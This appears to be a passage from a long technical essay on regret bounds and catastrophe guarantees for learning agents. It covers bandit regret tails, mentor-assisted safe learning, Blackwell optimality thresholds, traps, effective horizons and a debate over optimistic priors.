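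Fan and Glynn study bandit problems, in which no choice affects later rounds. Each time the agent chooses an inferior action, the regret of the run increases by the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. The total differs from run to run. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimised if its expected regret over T rounds grows as slowly as a classic lower bound allows, which is in proportion to log T.

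For many kinds of continuously varying reward, including Gaussian ones, they show that every optimised algorithm satisfies

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for all x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the two sides agree in their exponent, so they may still differ by slowly growing factors. Markov's inequality, which is the same division by the size of the loss that the conversion formula uses, gives an upper limit with the same exponent. For these algorithms, then, the pessimistic conversion is nearly exact.

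Suppose two actions have rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by 1, and let T be a million. A separate 2022 result by Fan and Glynn implies that a typical run has a regret of about 28, with a standard deviation of about 10. With the 1/x tail, ignoring the slowly growing factors, regret reaches 10,000 in about one run in 10,000. If regret followed a bell curve, a value that high would be about 950 standard deviations away and would effectively never happen.

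Large regret typically begins with a few poor rewards from the best action. The algorithm then estimates that the action is inferior and rarely tries it again, so it takes a very long time to correct the estimate. An optimised algorithm tries an action that seems inferior only about log T times, so the bad luck needs to last for only about log T trials. The probability of that is exponentially small in log T, so it shrinks only as a power of 1/T. The opposite error, overrating an inferior action, would require good luck to last for on the order of T trials, because the algorithm keeps choosing that action and collecting evidence about it.

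More exploration makes the tail lighter. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying exploration by 1+b changes the tail from 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b). Doubling exploration would thus reduce the chance of a regret above 10,000 from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, but it would also roughly double the typical regret. A designer who cares about disasters would accept that trade, but an algorithm chosen only for its expected regret would not include the extra exploration.

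If each reward is either 0 or 1, the tail is lighter than 1/x. For KL-UCB, a standard optimised algorithm, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a tail of about 1/x^3.3 when the two actions have success rates of 90% and 50%, 1/x^1.3 when the rates are 60% and 50%, and 1/x^1.03 when they are 51% and 50%. The tail gets heavier as the actions become harder to tell apart, though each wrong choice then adds less regret.

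*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader families of rewards. Its motivating example is a clinical trial, where large regret means that many patients receive the inferior treatment. The 1/x tail depends on a condition that requires, roughly, some rewards to be so low that they are about as surprising from the best action as from its rival. The paper shows that this condition fails for two common families, rewards confined to a fixed range and rewards with a known bound on some moment, so the 1/x tail is not inevitable in every environment of those families. It also proves an upper limit on the tail for an optimised algorithm, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower limit when rewards take only finitely many values.

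Even with this heavy tail, the chance of losing a fixed share of the reward falls roughly as 1/T, far faster than the rates for agents that face traps. But this rate depends on the designer having described the rewards correctly. Fan and Glynn show that if an algorithm is built for Gaussian rewards and the best action's rewards vary more than the algorithm was designed for, even its expected regret can grow as a power of T, with an exponent that can be close to 1.

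### Bounds with a stated probability

The commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* who wanted more than a limit had in mind a bound of the kind that learning theorists call "probably approximately correct". By time T, the agent would be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ, where δ depends on ε and T and falls as T grows. (The comment also has δ increase with ε. This is presumably a slip, since a looser tolerance is easier to meet.)

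Such a bound would separate the size of a loss from its probability. Suppose that, with probability at least 1−δ, the discounted sum of losses in a run stays below ε. If an action by step n loses Δ, and γⁿΔ is at least ε, then the run has broken this limit, so the chance of such an action is at most δ. With ε = 0.05, Δ = 0.5 and n = H, γⁿΔ is 0.18, which exceeds ε. If δ is one in a million, the designer could then claim that the chance of such an action is at most one in a million, even if the agent may lose up to 5% in every run. Expected regret gives the same assurance only if the agent loses less than 0.00002% on average.

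A regret bound can also hold with much higher confidence without becoming much larger. In the bound of Jaksch and colleagues, δ appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. For a run of a million steps, lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion raises their regret bound by about 43%, whereas the conversion formula would require an expected regret 50 million times smaller. However, their bound was already vacuous at a million steps before δ was lowered.

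The bound helps against permanent harm only if it counts losses from the first step. The commenter's phrase "by time T" doesn't specify which losses count, and a bound that judged the agent only from its position at time T would ignore any trap it had already entered, as optimality in the limit of time does. The environment of Jaksch and colleagues also has no traps, so the agent can make mistakes and correct them with later evidence. The commenter expected such bounds to be available for Markov decision processes but probably not for general environments. With traps, even a two-state process can be too hard, because the agent may have no evidence that an action is fatal until it takes it, unless the information comes from somewhere else.

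### Bounding catastrophe directly

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can learn from a mentor, and bounds the chance of catastrophe before bounding regret. The agent acts for T steps in a Markov decision process that may contain traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets it after a mistake. It never sees a reward. At each step it sees the current state and may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do there. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret keeps growing.

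Each state is a point in n-dimensional space. The central assumption, "local generalization", is that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, the consequences differ from those of the mentor's choice in the present state by at most L times the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class whose richness, measured by its VC dimension d, is limited. Finally, the next state must be somewhat unpredictable, in that no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution. This last condition is unnecessary if the class is limited by a stricter measure of richness.

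The agent works as follows.

1. A learning algorithm guesses what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. If the mentor has already shown that action in some state within distance ε, the agent follows the guess.
3. Otherwise the state counts as unfamiliar, and the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. The agent also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

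An error can therefore happen only when the guess is wrong and the mentor has taken the guessed action nearby. By local generalization, such an error adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. In one dimension, with L and the other factors set to 1, the number of wrong guesses grows as T^(1/4), but the designer can let ε shrink as T^(−1/2). Over 10⁸ steps the agent then makes about 100 wrong guesses, each adding at most 0.0001, so together they add at most about 1% to the chance of catastrophe.

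In n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues bound the total excess risk of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor in the same states, by a constant times

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ).

This bound covers the total chance of catastrophe over all T steps, and it tends to zero as T grows. A further theorem converts it into a bound on regret, the reverse of the conversion above. If the agent's choices steer it away from the mentor's course with a total probability of at most R, its expected reward at any step is at most about R below the mentor's, so the total shortfall is at most about R·T. Regret per step thus has the same bound as the total chance of catastrophe, up to a constant. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the agent asks in a shrinking share of its steps.

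The exponent depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With L, the logarithmic factor and all constants again set to 1, the required running times are as follows.

| Dimensions of the state | Steps for a 1% limit on catastrophe | Steps for a one-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10¹² | 10³⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹³² |

Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, n, is large. With n = 10 and T = 10⁸, the bound still allows questions on about 43% of steps. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

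So bounding catastrophe separately does not give smaller numbers, but it covers more kinds of harm. Because the agent never sees rewards, it behaves the same way whichever harm we consider. The bound on catastrophe therefore holds for every harm to which local generalization applies, including harms that no reward registers and harms that later heal. The poisoned river is covered if the mentor would not poison it and if copying the mentor from similar situations is nearly as safe. The drawback is that the mentor sets the standard. The agent can inherit the mentor's mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that it performs close to the mentor's level, whereas Kosoy's agent can end up performing far better than its advisor.

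The result also applies to a family of agents, one for each planned running time T, because the thresholds depend on T. An agent built for a longer run asks for help sooner. Plaut and colleagues remark that standard techniques remove the need to know T in advance. This seems wrong for the bound on catastrophe, at least if the mentor is optimal. A fixed agent's accumulated excess risk cannot fall as T grows, so it cannot tend to zero unless it is zero throughout.

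### The hot stove

Every conversion so far has assumed that later gains cannot cancel earlier losses. This assumption fails for some guarantees about agents whose hypotheses are incomplete. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Appel and Kosoy's bounds, measures regret against what the best policy could guarantee in the worst environment that a hypothesis allows. If the real environment is much more favourable than the worst one, the agent can waste the difference without incurring any regret.

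In an online discussion, a critic of the theory illustrated this with an agent that has learned, over many trials, that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then something pleasant and unexplained happens, such as a spell of good weather. The agent is now doing better than its worst case, so the guarantee no longer prevents it from touching the stove. The critic accepted that any learner must sometimes burn itself while exploring, but found it strange that good weather could undo what the agent had already learned.

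A defender of the theory agreed that the regret bound does not exclude this and gave a small example. At each step the agent sees either a good signal, which adds no loss, or a bad one, which adds a loss of 1. It also chooses between a harmless action, which adds no loss, and a wasteful one, which adds 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about where the signals come from, the worst case is a bad signal at every step, with a loss of 1 each time. Always choosing the harmless action is optimal against that case, but so is choosing the wasteful action after every good signal, because the loss on those steps is only 0.1. If half the signals turn out good, the first policy loses an average of 0.5 per step and the second 0.55, both far below the guaranteed maximum of 1.

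The defender doubted that a natural algorithm would behave this way. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a sensible optimal policy for it should touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not part of the guarantee, and the bad families built earlier satisfied their guarantee in the same way.

The defender also suggested that the critic was asking for too much. If the agent's hypotheses are rich enough, there may always be one under which touching the stove could do some good elsewhere, so the agent never finishes learning that touching it is simply bad. If so, the agent needs a further restriction to keep it away from actions it can take only once. The defender looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove, but withdrew the first candidate because two hypotheses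 can both be true of the same world without any single policy being optimal for both.

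## Whether the limit stands in for the horizon an agent really has

A defender of limits can say that letting γ approach one is shorthand for a horizon that is long compared with the time the agent needs to learn and to recover from its mistakes. Theorists who take this limit rarely have an infinitely patient agent in mind. If an agent needs a thousand steps to learn and has a horizon of ten million, treating the horizon as infinite changes very little. Whether the shorthand is accurate depends on facts about the agent's world that the limit leaves out.

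### The comparison with running times

In an online discussion in 2018, Kosoy compared her use of limits with the study of algorithms. Theorists usually begin with how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, although they ultimately care about particular inputs of finite size. She likewise starts with the limit in the discount factor and treats analysis at a fixed γ as a later step.

The comparison with running times holds when the constants are moderate and known. Suppose one program takes 100n steps on an input of size n and another takes n². The first is faster on every input larger than 100, so the growth rates correctly predict which program is faster on a million items. If the first program takes 10¹²·n steps instead, that prediction is wrong for every input smaller than a trillion. Bounds for agents that face traps are closer to the case with the large constant, since Kosoy's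 2019 bound with ten hypotheses becomes informative only at horizons of hundreds of millions of steps.

Constants also matter more for agents than for programs. A programmer can time two programs on real inputs and keep the faster one. Nobody can measure an agent's regret this way, because regret depends on what the best policy would have earned, and nobody can repeat a run that has ended in a trap. Also, one program handles inputs of every size, whereas a policy family has a separate agent for each γ, so tests of the agent built for H = 1,000 may reveal little about the one built for H = 1,000,000. Policy families are more like circuit families, which have a separate circuit for each input length and can solve problems that no single program can.

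Kosoy treats the limit as a starting point. In an essay on her research programme, she says its ultimate aim is "a quantitative theory of risk assessment", which she hopes to reach by starting with grossly oversimplified models and then removing their assumptions one by one. She expects the final analysis to need some parameters that are very hard to derive from first principles, because they involve people and the physical universe. Researchers might estimate them from the evolution of intelligence, human brains, experiments with weak AI systems and physics, and the solution should remain reliable even with cautious margins of error. This is a sensible order of work, and in adopting it Kosoy accepts that someone has to find these parameters before the theory can support a claim about a real agent.

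### Traps at a fixed discount factor

Kosoy's remark that traps become fuzzy at a fixed discount factor matters most for harms that take a long time to reverse. Suppose an accident stops all reward for 10,000 steps, and then everything returns to normal. The agent loses a fraction 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the value.

| Effective horizon H | Share of value the accident costs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |
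| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

This accident is not a trap in the limit, but for an agent with H = 1,000 it is effectively one, and it doesn't stop being one at any particular horizon. How much the accident matters depends on the ratio of the repair time to H, which is the ratio the shorthand refers to. The fuzzy concept is therefore more useful to a designer than the sharp one, provided that the designer knows how long repairs take.

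Conversely, an action that counts as a trap in the limit may be the best one at a short horizon.

### When the optimal policy stops changing

For an agent that already knows its environment, planning with a discount factor γ below one can give exactly the same optimal policies as the limit. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite decision process has a policy that is optimal at every γ close enough to one. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) studied the Blackwell threshold, the discount factor above which every optimal policy is of this kind. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many discount factors. A finite decision process has only finitely many policies that choose by the current state alone, so there is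 a last discount factor, below one, at which any two of them swap rank.

An agent has two options. Option A pays 1 once and then 0.5 forever. Option B pays nothing for ten steps and then 0.6 forever. Their normalised values are 1 − 0.5γ and 0.6γ¹⁰.

| Effective horizon H | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.209 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.594 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.6 |

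B becomes the better option above γ ≈ 0.9835, or H ≈ 61. A collects 5.5 more reward than B over the first ten steps. B then collects 0.1 more than A per step, so it needs another 55 steps to catch up, and slightly longer with discounting. If B's later reward is 0.501 per step instead of 0.6, its advantage is only 0.001 per step, and it becomes the better option only above H ≈ 5,500.

The shorthand is most justified in this case. When the horizon is above the threshold, a Blackwell-optimal policy has no regret. It cannot perform badly early on, because even one wasted reward would make it suboptimal. A designer who knows that the threshold is at H = 61 and runs the agent at H = 1,000 loses nothing by reasoning as if the horizon were infinite.

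The same reasoning does harm below the threshold. A is a trap by the limit's definition, because it gives up 0.1 of the value forever, but an agent that avoids this trap loses 0.34 of the value at H = 10. This explains why Kosoy's 2019 theorem requires γ to exceed the threshold of every hypothesis. Her agent follows policies optimal for long horizons, and her advisor avoids everything that is a trap in the limit, so both would choose B at H = 10.

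### How close to one the threshold can be

Grand-Clément and Petrik proved a general bound on the threshold. For decision processes with ten states, and with probabilities and rewards that are all multiples of one tenth from 0 to 1, it puts the threshold at a horizon of at most about 10⁵⁴⁷. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduced the number of digits in such bounds by a factor that grows with the number of states. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound for these processes to about 9.2×10¹².

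They also constructed a process of this size with a threshold of about 9×10⁹ steps, so the bound cannot be made much lower. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their example is a lottery in which the agent can earn 0.9 at every step or give up one step's reward for a ticket. A ticket wins only if nine draws in a row succeed, each with a one-in-ten chance, so the chance of winning is one in a billion. The prize is a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is 0.1 more per step than the agent would otherwise earn. Giving up 0.9 for a ticket is therefore worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds nine billion steps, or about 285 years at one step per second.

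In this environment, an agent using the policy that is best in the limit would buy a ticket at every opportunity. Even over a horizon of H = 1,000,000 steps, it would almost certainly never win, and it would earn about 0.09 per step instead of 0.9, a regret of about 0.81 per step.

Most environments are very different from this lottery. The example with options A and B needs twelve states when its final payment is 0.6. The general bound of Allamigeon and colleagues is then about 34,000 steps, but the true threshold is 61. Still, a designer who knows only the environment's size cannot rule out a threshold in the billions.

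A bound on the threshold also cannot depend on the number of states alone. If B's final payment is 0.5 + θ, the threshold is about H = 5.5/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches zero. At θ = 0, A is optimal at every γ and the threshold drops to zero. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, point out that such jumps make the threshold awkward to use when someone has to estimate the environment from noisy data. Environments with infinitely many states may have no threshold. In the earlier example where waiting raises the later reward, the best waiting time grows with H without limit.

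Grand-Clément and Petrik show that one way around these difficulties, computing the optimal policy at longer and longer horizons until it stops changing, can mislead. They construct decision processes in which two policies alternate as the optimal one as γ rises, with switching points that can be chosen freely. A process with only six states can have switches at horizons of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A designer who checked H = 50 and H = 5,000 would find the same policy optimal both times and might conclude that it had settled, but the other policy is better at H = 500 and at every horizon above 10,000.

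The wrong policy does little damage in that construction, though, because all rewards stop after a few steps. It loses a fixed number of rewards, so its regret shrinks as H grows. The Blackwell threshold is stricter than a designer usually needs, because it also depends on differences that hardly affect the value.

Getting the best long-run average is an easier goal, and for a known finite process it is enough to make regret vanish. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson for environments where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. With n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, discounted optimal policies have the best long-run average once H exceeds 8Wn³. For 100 states and rewards in tenths (W = 5), this threshold is 40 million steps. The best general bound on the full Blackwell threshold in the same environments is about 4×10³⁰.

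### Knowing the best policy and finding it

The threshold determines which policy is optimal for someone who knows the environment, but not how long an agent takes to find that policy. In the earlier lock with thirty binary digits, entering the right key is optimal at every discount factor above zero, so the Blackwell threshold is zero. An agent that doesn't know the key still needs about 510 years on average to find it.

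Even in the example with options A and B, the two time scales differ. Suppose B's final payments are coin flips that pay 1 with probability 0.501 and otherwise nothing. B is the better option for any horizon above about 5,500 steps. But estimating the probability from past flips with a standard error of 0.0005, half the difference between 0.501 and 0.5, would take about a million flips. If B's advantage shrinks tenfold, the threshold grows tenfold and the number of flips needed grows a hundredfold.

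Boone and Tuynman studied an agent that explores an unknown environment with finitely many states and recommends a policy at every step. The agent can get from any state to any other, so the environment has no traps. It chooses actions at random, estimates the environment from what it has seen, and after t steps treats actions as tied when they differ by less than t^(−1/4). They prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation tends to zero, even when the agent is looking for a Blackwell-optimal policy.

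However, the agent may never know when it has succeeded. An algorithm of this kind can stop in finite time with a stated confidence only if the environment has a unique "Bellman optimal" policy, meaning one that passes a test on its long-run average and then on its earlier gains and losses. In the paper's example, one policy earns a long-run average of 2 per step and another earns 2 + θ. If θ is exactly zero, the first is better because it collects a reward at the start. But no amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero rather than slightly positive, so the agent can never certify its choice.

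For an agent with one fixed γ, this impossibility is less serious than it sounds. If θ is tiny compared with 1/H, choosing the wrong policy loses only a few steps' worth of reward, so a designer who accepts a small regret does not have to find out which policy is better. The result still shows that the defender cannot simply run a learner until it reaches the limit, because in some environments no observation shows that it has.

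### Worlds that change or end

The shorthand assumes that a longer horizon gives the agent more of the same world. One participant in the 2018 discussion questioned this, citing the second law of thermodynamics. The participant argued that if a trap is a set of states an agent cannot leave, then rising entropy leads every agent into traps, and a theory that assumes there are no traps excludes the real universe. Kosoy answered that an outcome no action can prevent, such as the heat death of the universe, is not a trap by her definition. She added that the definition is not very useful in that case, and that a more precise treatment requires analysis at a fixed discount factor.

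An agent's regret can vanish in the limit even if it loses all the reward it could have earned. Suppose the world ends after a million steps, whatever the agent does, and all rewards are zero from then on. Until then, a good agent earns 1 per step. Another agent destroys everything on its first step and earns nothing. Its regret is the whole value that was available, 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which goes to 0 as γ → 1.

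| Effective horizon H | Regret of the destructive agent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.01% |

As γ approaches one, nearly all the weight falls on the time after the world ends, so regret tends to zero for every policy. The discount-limit guarantee then holds but rules out no policy. At H = 1,000, the time after the world ends carries almost no weight, and destroying everything is plainly a trap. The limit is informative about this agent only if H is much longer than the agent's learning time and much shorter than the life of the world.

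A random end has a similar effect. If the world has a 0.001 chance of ending at each step, an agent with H = 1,000,000 can expect to collect rewards for only about 999 discounted steps, and a larger H hardly increases that number. If an agent needs 10,000 steps to learn, the world will probably end before it can benefit from what it has learned, however large H is.

A changing environment can make the limit as misleading as a finite lifetime can. Suppose the better of two actions switches every 1,000 steps, on a fixed schedule that the agent does not know, and the agent loses 100 rewards each time before it notices. The best policy for this environment follows the schedule and loses nothing. The agent's regret is about 10% at H = 10,000 and at every longer horizon. The claim that regret becomes negligible in the limit is therefore false here as well as uninformative, because the agent has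 to keep relearning and the reward it loses while doing so never becomes a small share of the total.

### Hazards that a longer horizon adds

The theorems hold the class of environments fixed as γ rises, but designers who lengthen an agent's horizon usually have to enlarge the class too. For a delivery robot with a horizon of an hour, the class has to cover streets and traffic. With a horizon of a year, it also has to cover winter, wear in the robot's parts, and people who learn to exploit the robot's habits.

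The longer horizon also creates new traps. Suppose that one way of charging the battery ruins the robot after 5,000 hours. If the robot takes a step every second and has a horizon of an hour, a loss that far away has a weight of e^(−5000), so the choice of charging method makes practically no difference. With a horizon of a year, more than half the weight lies after the failure. Raising γ has turned a harmless choice into a trap, and the agent may have no data about the failure.

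Kosoy's 2019 bound depends on N⁶·ln N/H, where N is the number of hypotheses in the class and H is the horizon, so it shrinks only if N grows more slowly than the sixth root of H. If a designer makes the horizon a million times as long, the bound improves only if the number of hypotheses grows less than tenfold. If the new horizon requires twenty times as many, the bound gets worse, even though it would have improved had the class stayed the same. The other constants may rise too, since a larger world usually offers more actions and more serious mistakes.

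Kosoy's 2017 definitions do allow the environment to change with the time scale. She introduced this for worlds that contain several agents, all of whose horizons grow together. The formalism can therefore describe a world that becomes more complicated as the agent becomes more patient. But the designer then has to specify a sequence of worlds, only one of which is real, and show that the theorem's assumptions hold along that sequence.

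### Assumptions that grow with the horizon

Some theorems need stronger assumptions about the world as γ rises. For example, Kosoy's 2017 theorem needs β, the strength of the advisor's preference for better actions, to grow faster than H^(2/3). If an action loses a share Δ of the normalised value, the advisor must be at least e^(βΔ) times less likely to choose it than to choose its favourite action.

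A commenter on the 2017 post traced this exponent to a balance between two losses. With the agent's delegation threshold of 1/(β·H^(1/3)), the losses from acting alone add up to H^(2/3)/β over about H steps. The agent also delegates on the order of H^(2/3) times and, because the advisor is imperfect, loses roughly 1/β each time, which adds another H^(2/3)/β. Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than H^(2/3).

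The condition applies only in the limit, but the border value H^(2/3), with a constant factor of 1, shows how strict it is about traps.

| Effective horizon H | Border value of β | Chance of choosing a trap that loses everything | Weight of an action that wastes one reward, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | at most e^(−100), about 4×10⁻⁴⁴ | up to 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | at most e^(−10000), below 10⁻⁴³⁴² | up to 99% |

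The advisor may give almost no weight to wasted steps. As the horizon grows, it may give them even less, but its advice about ruin must become more reliable.

Kosoy offered an example to suggest that the condition is mild. The reward depends only on the last action and observation, and the advisor favours actions with higher immediate rewards, with a fixed strength of preference. The advisor's β grows in proportion to H, faster than the theorem requires, even though the advisor never changes, because each mistake loses one reward, which is a smaller share of the value at a longer horizon. But this environment has no traps. A trap takes away the same share of the value at any horizon, so the advisor's probability of entering one has to fall as the horizon grows.

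An advisor that compared the total future rewards of its options could meet the condition with traps present, since a trap destroys more reward when the horizon is longer. But the advisor would have to become more reliable as the stakes grew. If a human operator has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the wrong button at each decision, raising γ does not reduce that chance. It corresponds to a β of at most 13.8, which H^(2/3) exceeds once H is above about 51. Reducing the chance to one in a trillion raises that horizon only to about 145.

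With such an operator, raising γ makes the guarantee worse. If β stays at 13.8, each of the two losses in the commenter's estimate is about 34% at H = 10 and 100% at H = 51. The theorem remains true, but it concerns a sequence of advisors that keep getting better, and an operator with a fixed β does not follow that sequence.

Kosoy's 2019 theorem replaces the growing requirement with an absolute one, that the advisor never enters a trap. An operator with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip on each delegation violates this at every γ. Some violations may do little harm in practice, but they matter more as the horizon H grows. Her bound on the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4), so if the true number is close to the bound, a fixed chance of a slip on each delegation produces more expected slips at longer horizons. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses, the operator would be expected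 to make about eight fatal slips over 8.2 million delegations.

### Comparing the time scales

To decide whether a limit is a fair guide to a particular agent, a designer can compare H with the time the agent needs to learn, the time it needs to recover from its mistakes, and the time until its world changes or ends. The limit is informative about recoverable mistakes when H is much longer than the total time spent on learning and recovery, and the world stays the same for much longer than H.

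The recovery time is often the easiest of the three to estimate. Kosoy relates the reward an agent loses from a non-fatal error to how quickly the influence of the environment's starting point fades under the optimal policy. If that influence shrinks as F·λⁿ after n steps, and the environment's longest cycle has length P, the agent loses at most about F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P steps' worth of reward. With F = P = 1, this bound is 20 steps for λ = 0.9 and 2,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

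Learning usually takes much longer than the period over which an environment resets or forgets the past. In her essay, Kosoy observes that known regret bounds have a "trial and error" form, in which the agent needs many such periods. She considers this unsatisfactory because an agent with a good model should be able to predict consequences without waiting for a full cycle. One of her proposals is to study environments with fast processes nested inside slow ones, such as daily routines within a changing economy. At a single γ, an agent's horizon may then be long relative to the fast processes and short relative to the slow ones, so it has to be compared with each process separately.

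Suppose a warehouse robot takes one step per second. It needs 20,000 steps to learn a new layout, and it makes ten mistakes along the way, each of which takes another 2,000 steps to recover from. The layout changes every ten million steps, or roughly every four months. Learning and recovery together take about 40,000 steps for each layout.

| Effective horizon H | Approximate loss from learning and recovery |
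|---|---|
| 10,000 steps (about 3 hours) | nearly everything |
| 1,000,000 steps (12 days) | 4% |
| 1,000,000,000 steps (32 years) | 0.4% |

The limit is useless as a guide when the horizon is three hours. It is a reasonable guide at 12 days, and anyone who wants a smaller loss can see how much a longer horizon would help. Beyond a few years the loss stops falling, because the robot has to learn each new layout, and it stays at about 0.4% however close γ comes to one.

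Any harm from which the robot cannot recover needs a separate entry. If a wrong turn can send the robot down a lift shaft, its recovery time is infinite, and no choice of H makes the loss small. For that entry, the designer needs the probability of a fall and evidence that the person or mechanism keeping the robot away from the shaft is reliable enough for the number of decisions it will face.

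## What to ask for when no learner can be safe in every environment

An agent can get no evidence of some dangers before they harm it, and no choice of horizon helps with those. In an online discussion in 2018, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, A and B. One button sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent can only find out which is which by pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to Hell.

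Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and Hell gives 0. If the agent presses A with probability p and B with probability q, its regret is at least 1 − p when A leads to Heaven and at least 1 − q when B does. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, the two regrets sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This is true at every γ, so a theorem that gives an explicit rate is no better here than one that proves only a limit.

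Removing the deadline changes little. Suppose the agent may walk away from the panel and earn 0.6 per step forever. Walking away has a regret of 0.4 whichever button is good, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. It is also safe, but it fails the requirement that regret vanish, just as a coin toss does.

Whether the panel contains a trap depends on how one describes the uncertainty. Kosoy pointed out that if a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven, there is one environment instead of two. Pressing A immediately then incurs no regret, although the chance of Hell is 50% under either description.

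### The case against vanishing regret

A learnable class cannot contain both versions of the panel, and Kosoy asked what assumption could exclude one of them. Her critic wanted to keep both and give up asymptotic optimality, which the critic thought could apply to "bounded optimization problems" but not to "civilization-level steering problems". The critic preferred something like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under one fixed prior and has no guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments.

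The critic also doubted that an agent with vanishing regret could be useful and still have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. An agent like the one in Kosoy's 2019 theorem regularly draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. If it gives 5% credence to the idea that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because war would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time, it starts a war with probability 5% in each learning period. If its beliefs don't change, the chance of war reaches 40% after ten periods and 90% after 45.

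A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would start the war only if the gain under the favourable hypothesis were more than 19 times the loss under the other. The example also leaves out a safeguard in Kosoy's 2019 agent, which hands the decision to its advisor if some hypothesis still under consideration implies that the advisor would never start a war. But the critic's point does not depend on random draws. If starting a war is the only way to learn which hypothesis is true, the agent faces a two-button panel, and it can have low regret under the favourable hypothesis only by starting the war.

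Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the favourable hypothesis first. Its initial policy suits the likelier view that war is bad, so it would be losing value quickly if war were good, and she wanted the agent to penalise hypotheses on that ground. She then proposed an "optimistic" prior, in which the weight of an environment μ is proportional to

ξ₀(μ) · e^(−c·R(μ)).

Here ξ₀(μ) is the original prior weight, c sets the degree of optimism, and R(μ) is the regret in μ of an agent that acts almost optimally under the optimistic prior. The optimistic prior therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that the policy it leads to must reproduce the same weights.

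Suppose that keeping the peace loses half the value if war is good, that war loses everything if war is bad, and that c = 10. If we ignore the small errors that Kosoy allows in the agent's policy, an agent that keeps the peace gives the hypothesis that war is good a weight of 0.035% instead of 5%. But the equation has another solution. An agent that starts the war would have a regret of 1 if war were bad, so it is more than 99.9% sure that war is good. Kosoy suggested that one might keep only the Pareto-efficient solutions, which here would select peace. That doesn't help on the two-button panel, where an agent is 99.995% sure, without any evidence, that whichever button it presses leads to Heaven.

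The proposal reduces a hypothesis's weight because the agent would do badly if it were true, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning does so when the hypothesis predicts the observations badly. The critic called the proposal a hack and compared it to assuming that things "magically end up lower than you expected" instead of having a theory of gravity. This criticism seems right for dangers that the agent cannot test.

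### What a good average leaves unexplained

Kosoy did not accept the critic's alternative because a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior but may not do well in the actual world. She argued that a theory of intelligence should not make an intelligent agent's success in this world a coincidence. People worry that an unaligned AI would kill them in this universe, "not just in some counterfactual universes". She also thought the theory should explain why intelligent agents outcompete those that run on instinct, and how evolution in a rather restricted environment could produce general intelligence.

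Her example of a bad outcome is what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose that lifting its left arm would raise an agent's reward from 0.5 to 0.6 per step forever, but its prior assigns a probability above 1/6 to the hypothesis that lifting the arm leads to Hell. The Bayes-optimal agent never lifts its arm, so it never learns that lifting it is harmless, and its regret is 0.1 at every γ. The hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favours simplicity could give it a lot of weight.

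The critic replied that evolution removes the coincidence, because it tries many priors and keeps those that work. But the critic came to agree that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough. The critic knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

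Kosoy added that some optimism has a good track record. Scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, and they had few other ways to make progress. This track record is weak evidence, though, because nobody would have survived to record an experiment that destroyed the world.

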